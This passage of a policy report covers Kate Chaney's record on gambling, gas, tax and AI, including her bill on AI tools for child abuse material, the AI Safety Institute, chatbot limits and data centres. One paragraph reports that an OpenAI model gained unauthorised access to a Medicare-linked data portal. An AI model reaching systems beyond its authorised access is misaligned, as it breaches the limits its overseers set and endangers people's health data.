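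In the joint statement on committee reports, Chaney said Australians had lost $85 billion to gambling since the Murphy report. That figure needs caution as a measure of the cost of delay, because it covers all gambling, including poker machines, and an online advertising ban would have prevented only some of the losses. In August 2026 she asked for an independent review of the new restrictions, which could show whether they reduce losses.

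### Gas and emissions in a mining state

Climate 200 lists decarbonising Western Australia's economy among Chaney's priorities. Decarbonisation is harder to argue for in Perth than in Sydney or Melbourne because the state depends heavily on mining and gas exports. Chaney presses for faster emissions cuts but has not committed to ending new gas projects, which the AYCC criticised in its scorecard.

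The resources industry says gas provides jobs and public revenue, backs up wind and solar power, and can replace coal in Asian power stations. The arguments about jobs, revenue and backup power are strong in Western Australia. The argument about replacing coal depends on what importers would otherwise use, since gas that displaces new solar or wind power adds to emissions.

The Liberals have moved further from Chaney's position on climate. In *E news July 2025*, Chaney (2025) told constituents that the state's Liberals had joined the National MP Barnaby Joyce in calling for Australia to abandon its net zero target. She feared that this gave Labor "a low bar to clear on climate". The federal Liberals dropped the target that November, citing the cost of energy. Chaney was also one of many who lobbied on the government's 2035 emissions target. She had argued in August for an ambitious target,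 and the government chose a cut of 62 to 70 per cent from 2005 levels.

Chaney has defended Western Australia's existing gas supply rules, which require exporters to keep some gas for local users. When the government proposed a national scheme in October 2026, she supported the minister's plan to exempt facilities covered by the state scheme. According to OpenAustralia's *Kate Chaney, former Representative*, a mistitled page of her recent speeches, she offered what she called "a modest amendment" on how the two schemes would work together.

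She has also taken up plastic waste. In July 2026 she and Sophie Scamps, another independent, proposed that packaging producers should pay for the waste they create.

### Tax and fairness between generations

Chaney describes herself as "economically sensible and socially progressive". In October 2022 she called on Labor to abandon the stage three tax cuts, which the Coalition had legislated in 2019 to begin in July 2024. They would have applied a single 30 per cent rate to income between $45,000 and $200,000 and given the largest savings to people earning $200,000 or more. Many of her constituents stood to gain from the cuts, but Chaney said it did not make sense to proceed "right now" and that the government could achieve a lot with the $243 billion they would cost.

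The Liberals replied that Labor had promised to keep the cuts, and that without them inflation would push ordinary earners into higher tax brackets. In January 2024 Labor changed the cuts, roughly halving the saving for someone on $200,000, from $9,075 a year to $4,529, and giving more to people on lower incomes. But the new version cost about as much as the original over its first four years, so it did little for the budget repair Chaney had wanted.

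More broadly, Chaney argues that Australia taxes wages more heavily than wealth, which favours older people who already own assets. Chaney (2025), in *E News August 2025*, said she had proposed a "progressive GST model" before the government's economic reform roundtable. The GST is a 10 per cent tax on most goods and services. Her plan would have raised it to 15 per cent and extended it to currently exempt items such as fresh food, while paying every adult $3,300 a year. That equals the 15 per cent tax on $22,000 of spending, so people who spent less would receive more than they paid in GST.

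The plan, which Labor did not adopt, would have taxed retired people's savings as they spent them, and the payment addresses the usual objection that a GST hurts the poor. However, someone on a low income with high medical or education costs could still be worse off, and a later government could let the payment fall behind prices.

In October 2026 Chaney supported the intent of government bills to change capital gains tax and set a minimum tax on discretionary trusts, which let families direct income to relatives who pay lower tax rates. She welcomed concessions the government made after consultation but said family businesses had to make major decisions quickly without knowing the cost. On that point she was close to the Liberals, who generally oppose higher taxes on investment.

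### What she has changed

Chaney spoke in 132 debates in the year to late 2026, well above average for the House, according to OpenAustralia. This count is a better measure of her effort than of her influence. Labor turned to the Coalition when it needed support in the Senate on gambling and election funding.

Her own bills have mainly put proposals on the record. She has introduced bills on elections, gambling and, in 2025, AI tools for making child abuse material, as well as one to allow voluntary assisted dying consultations by phone or video. Federal law prevents these consultations even though the states have legalised assisted dying, and patients far from a doctor may be too ill to travel. The main argument for meeting in person is that doctors may more easily notice confusion or pressure from relatives. Labor's national conference adopted a policy in favour of telehealth in July 2026,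 according to Chaney's press page, but the restriction was still in force in August.

Amendments can offer firmer evidence, because an accepted change appears in the text of a law. The clearest examples are those she secured in October 2026 to the digital duty of care. A second reading amendment, however, puts an opinion to the House without changing the bill. In 2025 she opposed government plans to widen cabinet secrecy, charge fees for freedom of information requests and ban anonymous requests. Chaney (2025) said in *E News November 2025* that she had moved a second reading amendment calling for an independent review of the whole Freedom of Information Act.

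It is much harder to credit Chaney with government measures that resemble her proposals. Labor's funding law lowered the disclosure threshold, as she had urged, but her bill and Labor's both followed the same committee inquiry. Labor also rewrote the stage three cuts 15 months after she spoke against them, but economists, welfare groups and other crossbenchers had made similar calls. In *My Private Members Bill*, Chaney (2023) argued more modestly that private members' bills can change the debate and that later laws can reuse parts of them.

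## Positions and work on artificial intelligence

Chaney's work on AI began with criminal law. In July 2025, less than three months after her re-election, she introduced a private member's bill against AI tools made for producing child abuse material. A year later she was arguing for 18 policies, on subjects including chatbots, data centres and company tax.

### The bill on child abuse material

Australian law already banned child abuse material, including computer-generated images, but did not specifically ban the software used to make it. In the radio interview *Kate Chaney Urges Stronger Laws on AI Tools Driving Child Abuse Material* (2025), Chaney explained that this left a gap in the criminal law, because offenders could keep a tool built for this purpose and delete the images. She wanted to make obtaining the tool a crime in itself.

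The text of the bill, Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (2025), contains two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison:

- downloading, accessing, supplying or offering a technology whose "sole or dominant purpose" is to create child abuse material
- collecting, scraping or distributing data with the intention of training or creating such a technology

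Both offences apply only to conduct over a phone or internet service. Police and intelligence officers have a defence if they act reasonably in the course of their duties. Other people have a defence if their conduct helps to enforce the law or administer justice, or if it is part of research that the minister responsible for the federal police has approved in writing. A researcher without that approval could not rely on the research defence, even with good motives.

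The phrase "sole or dominant purpose" protects the makers of ordinary image generators. It also means that someone who misuses an ordinary generator commits neither of the new offences, though the resulting images are still illegal. Chaney spoke of criminalising possession, but the bill does not cover possession alone. Parliament of Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum and Statement of Compatibility with Human Rights* (2025), which Chaney circulated with the bill, refers to a new offence of generating the material, but the bill contains no such offence.

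Chaney explains on her website, in *Criminal Code Amendment Bill*, that the bill responded to recommendations from a national roundtable on child safety. She worked on the bill with the Australian branch of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children. The federal police union, AFPA (2025), also supported it, arguing that investigators lose time working out whether the child in an image is real. The union has first-hand knowledge of that problem, but its support for a new police power is unsurprising.

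On 2 September 2025 the government announced plans to restrict access to "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, and to undetectable online stalking tools. Chaney called the nudify announcement "fantastic" but said it dealt with a different problem. The government planned to regulate access to a broad class of apps, while her bill would make individuals criminally liable for obtaining a much narrower class. MLex (2026), summarising an official statement from July 2026, still described the ban on nudify apps as work in progress.

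Chaney's page on the bill records its introduction but no vote. In July 2026 she still listed AI-generated child abuse material among the problems the government needed to address.

### The case for an AI Safety Institute

Chaney (2025) next proposed a public body of technical experts in *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, published that November. The institute would identify and monitor risks, work with similar institutes and AI developers overseas, and advise Australian regulators and policymakers. It would test AI systems before and after their release and investigate cases of harm, but it would have no power to regulate. Chaney reasoned that Australia already had regulators for privacy, consumer protection and health, and that many of them lacked the expertise to deal with AI.

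She also wanted the institute to work differently from those overseas, which she said tended to concentrate on unlikely catastrophes. She wrote that an Australian institute should check whether a new model could help someone make chemical weapons, but should also watch for harms such as chatbots' involvement in suicides.

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in the same month. Like the body Chaney proposed, it assesses advanced AI and advises regulators but does not regulate. Her paper probably did not prompt the decision, because Australia had already joined an international network of such institutes. According to Chaney, Kenya was the only other member without an institute.

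In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) then asked for the institute's budget to rise from $30 million over four years to $100 million a year, more than 13 times as much. She pointed out that Britain's institute received 16 times Australia's funding and had early access to leading models for safety testing, including Anthropic's Mythos. She also argued that a government without its own experts may fall back on heavy-handed regulation.

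The British comparison makes the $100 million request look more modest than it is. On Chaney's figures, Britain spends about $120 million a year for a population roughly two and a half times as large, so $100 million would be about twice the British spending per person. It is also unclear whether access depends mainly on money. By the start of April 2026, the government had already signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, an American AI company, that promised collaboration with Australia's institute. The stronger part of Chaney's argument is that a small institute may still be unable to do much with the access it gets.

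On 1 April, Kate Chaney welcomed that memorandum but complained that it was mostly about existential risks, such as loss of control over AI or its use in making biological weapons. She said that AI was already weakening children's critical thinking and helping to spread scams and misinformation. She also asked for a law on automated decisions by government, citing Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income averaging to issue unlawful debt notices to welfare recipients.

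### Eighteen recommendations

In June 2026 Chaney brought these demands together in *AI Discussion Paper*, after consulting her constituents and 30 experts from universities, industry and community organisations. The paper conceded that nobody knew how powerful AI would become, and that the excitement might produce little more than very good chatbots. It argued that governments should prepare because of this uncertainty, since waiting would leave the decisions to overseas companies.

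The paper has 18 recommendations under five goals. The main ones are:

- **Structures:** proper funding for the AI Safety Institute.
- **Opportunities:** a National AI Missions program for disaster prediction, farming, clean energy and health research using Medicare data.
- **Current harms:** a digital duty of care, limits on children's use of AI companions, and action on deepfakes and disinformation.
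- **Emerging risks:** a review of how existing laws would cope with more advanced AI, and transparency requirements for the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models.
- **Sharing the benefits:** binding rules for data centres and more tax from international technology companies.

Chaney also used a survey of her electorate to support the paper. In *SEIZING THE REINS ON AI*, Chaney (2026) told constituents that respondents were four times more likely to be concerned about AI than optimistic. Eight in ten did not think the government was doing enough, and the same proportion doubted that current policies would ensure that Australians, rather than overseas companies, benefited. In her summary, she did not state how many people responded or how her office found them. If constituents chose whether to take part, as is usual for a community survey, people already worried about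 AI were probably more likely to answer. The results are a fair guide to what engaged constituents were telling her, but not to opinion across Curtin. Better evidence on the same point comes from national research she had cited in November, which found that 81 per cent of Australians wanted the government to play a stronger role in overseeing AI.

### Chatbots and children

The proposal that attracted the most attention was to extend Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 to cover AI chatbots. Chaney argued that governments had waited too long to act on social media and were about to repeat the mistake. In her summary of a news report, *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026), she said that acting now would avoid "mopping up the damage in 15 years time". The report also quoted Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University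 of Melbourne, who warned that companion apps tend to agree with their users and can encourage delusional thinking.

How much the extension would change depends on which products it covers. Chaney's newsletter mentions companion apps that simulate emotional intimacy with children. Her media release *Chaney Slams Government Dithering on AI Policy* (2026) refers to "all AI chatbots and companions that simulate emotional intimacy", which could be read much more broadly. Figures from eSafety, the online safety regulator, reported in a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026), show how large the difference is. About 8 per cent of Australians aged 10 to 17, or 200,000 children, had used a companion app, while 79 per cent had used either a companion or a general AI assistant.

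The government rejected a blanket ban on teenagers using chatbots. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said existing laws already protected young people from AI-related harms. Some children's advocates also question bans. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation (2026), a child safety charity, reported on a discussion with 16 experts and concluded that removing under-16s, as Australia had done with social media, "will not be an option for AI". This is a convincing objection to banning all chatbots, because children encounter them in search engines and schoolwork. It is less convincing against a ban on companion apps alone, though such a ban might send children to general assistants, which can also act as companions.

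The digital duty of care, which Labor had already promised, would instead require companies to make their products safer for everyone. When the government released an issues paper in May 2026, Chaney said it did not do enough about chatbots and AI companions. By October the proposed framework expressly included chatbots, according to The Point's *AI Select Committee*, an opinion article by Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance.

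### Data centres and tax

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, use large amounts of electricity and water. In March 2026 the government published voluntary expectations for their developers, which Chaney wanted it to make binding. In July she set out her own conditions in *Chaney welcomes national approach on AI but says Government is still lagging* (2026). Developers would have to meet their lifetime energy needs entirely from additional renewable sources, meet minimum standards for water and energy efficiency, consult nearby communities and disclose what they use. They would also have to give public-interest researchers and universities free or cheap computing time.

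The word "additional" matters most because a data centre that buys power from an existing wind farm leaves other customers to use more gas or coal, so total emissions may still rise. Requiring new generation addresses this but makes each project more expensive. The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* argued for standards that are "targeted and proportionate", because rules meant to solve every problem could deter investment. Chaney's energy condition is easy to defend on those terms. Free computing for universities is a worthwhile aim but has little to do with the harm a data centre causes.

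Chaney says that technology companies avoid paying much tax in Australia by routing their profits through low-tax countries. In her July statement, she asked for "an effective mechanism" to keep some of the value of AI in the country, but did not choose one. Companies could avoid a tax on profits in the way she describes, while a tax on revenue would also fall on companies that make no profit. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies.

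### Existing law or new law

The Australian Government rejected a single AI Act in its National AI Plan of December 2025. In its response to an earlier Senate inquiry, it compared AI to electricity and the internet, which affect every industry. On this view, financial regulators should oversee a bank's use of AI and health regulators a hospital's, and a separate AI law would duplicate rules they already enforce. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said in July 2026 that every relevant regulator would pursue AI safety using existing laws, with new powers and tougher enforcement where necessary.

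According to Kate Chaney MP's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Chaney does not necessarily support one comprehensive AI Act, and her plan for the AI Safety Institute relied on existing regulators. She criticised the government for taking "a hands-off approach" and moving too slowly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with her that new laws were needed but thought it mattered little whether Parliament put them in one Act or several.

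The government's record gave her some grounds for this. UTS (2026) listed several initiatives since 2022 that "went nowhere", including a proposal for mandatory guardrails and an AI expert group. But on 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his own department and mandatory standards. Chaney said the announcement dealt with two of her 18 priorities, copyright and data centres. Five days later the government listed more plans, including privacy reforms and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

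The largest step came on 10 November, when Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies. This followed a security breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The public did not learn of the breach until September. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and notify the government of incidents quickly, with significant penalties for breaches. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, added that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, which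 are unrelated to Chaney's 18.

The table compares her main proposals with the government's position.

| Chaney's proposal | Government's position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding rules for data centres | Promised mandatory standards in July, with legislation expected in early 2027 |
| Fair payment for creators whose work trains AI | Was consulting on copyright reform |
| Digital duty of care | Proposed a framework that includes chatbots |
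| Law on automated government decisions | Promised a framework in July |
| Incident reporting and transparency from frontier developers | Announced both on 10 November, with a regulator |
| Under-16 ban extended to AI companions | Rejected a blanket chatbot ban in June |
| $100 million a year for the AI Safety Institute | Had committed $30 million over four years |
| National AI Missions, and more tax from technology companies | Included neither in the July plan, by Chaney's account |

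The government had therefore made promises matching at least five of her recommendations, though most were not yet law. It went beyond the transparency she had listed in June for frontier companies by proposing a regulator that could enforce penalties. The breach explains that step better than her lobbying does. Even OpenAI said it would support mandatory incident reporting. The result is slightly at odds with her priorities, because she had spent a year asking ministers to pay more attention to everyday harms, and their strongest measures concern the most advanced models.

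### The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

Parliament set up the committee on 20 August 2026. Chaney played a supporting role in its creation. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, called it "the Opposition's initiative" and thanked nobody on the crossbench. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz, also described it as a Coalition initiative that the government agreed to support. Chaney could argue for an inquiry, but Labor's majority in the House meant it needed the government's support.

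She did get a seat on the committee. A petition addressed to her, GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), described her in September as the only independent on a committee dominated by Labor and the Coalition. The petitioner complained that the public had 16 working days to make submissions on 14 terms of reference, and suspected that the major parties had already decided the findings. The evidence did not fully support that suspicion, but the timetable was very short for an inquiry that covered national security, copyright, jobs and data centres, with a final report due by 30 November.

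In October the committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, and recommended a review of copyright settings. The chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, said members had reached consensus on the letter, although not all of them agreed with the overall approach.

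The letter soon caused an argument about the committee's independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. A senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages. David Pocock, an independent senator, said the committee's work was serving "a political purpose". Briskey and her Liberal deputy, Jonathon Duniam, insisted it was working independently. Pocock also said the chair had no time to consider changes, so the notes may not have altered the letter. Even so, an inquiry meant to scrutinise the government should not have shown it drafts.

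Others thought the committee was too gentle with the companies. Walsh wrote that it was "disappointing" that members had not asked harder questions of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. In *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, Brookes (2026) reported that when Walsh appeared as a witness, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions himself.

Newland's criticism is the most relevant to Chaney's own work. Newland wrote in mid-October that members had neglected harms that were already happening, and that their questions had not covered AI-generated child abuse material or fake sexual images of women. If she is right, no member, including Chaney, had yet pressed the companies on the subject of Chaney's own bill. However, hearings were still under way, and members could have raised it later.

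The final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, they included a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, a way to pay creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI. The report also supported the safety regulator that Albanese had announced two weeks earlier.

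Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, attributes it to him alone and does not mention Chaney, which suggests she did not sign it, though she may have added comments of her own. Pocock accused the major parties of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians and opposed any change to copyright law without the consent of most rights holders. He also proposed a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue, a more definite answer to the tax question than Chaney had given in July.

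Chaney and Pocock largely agree on data centres, and both want genuine community consultation and new renewable power. But Pocock wants the government to stop approving data centres until strict rules are in place, and Chaney's July conditions did not include a pause.
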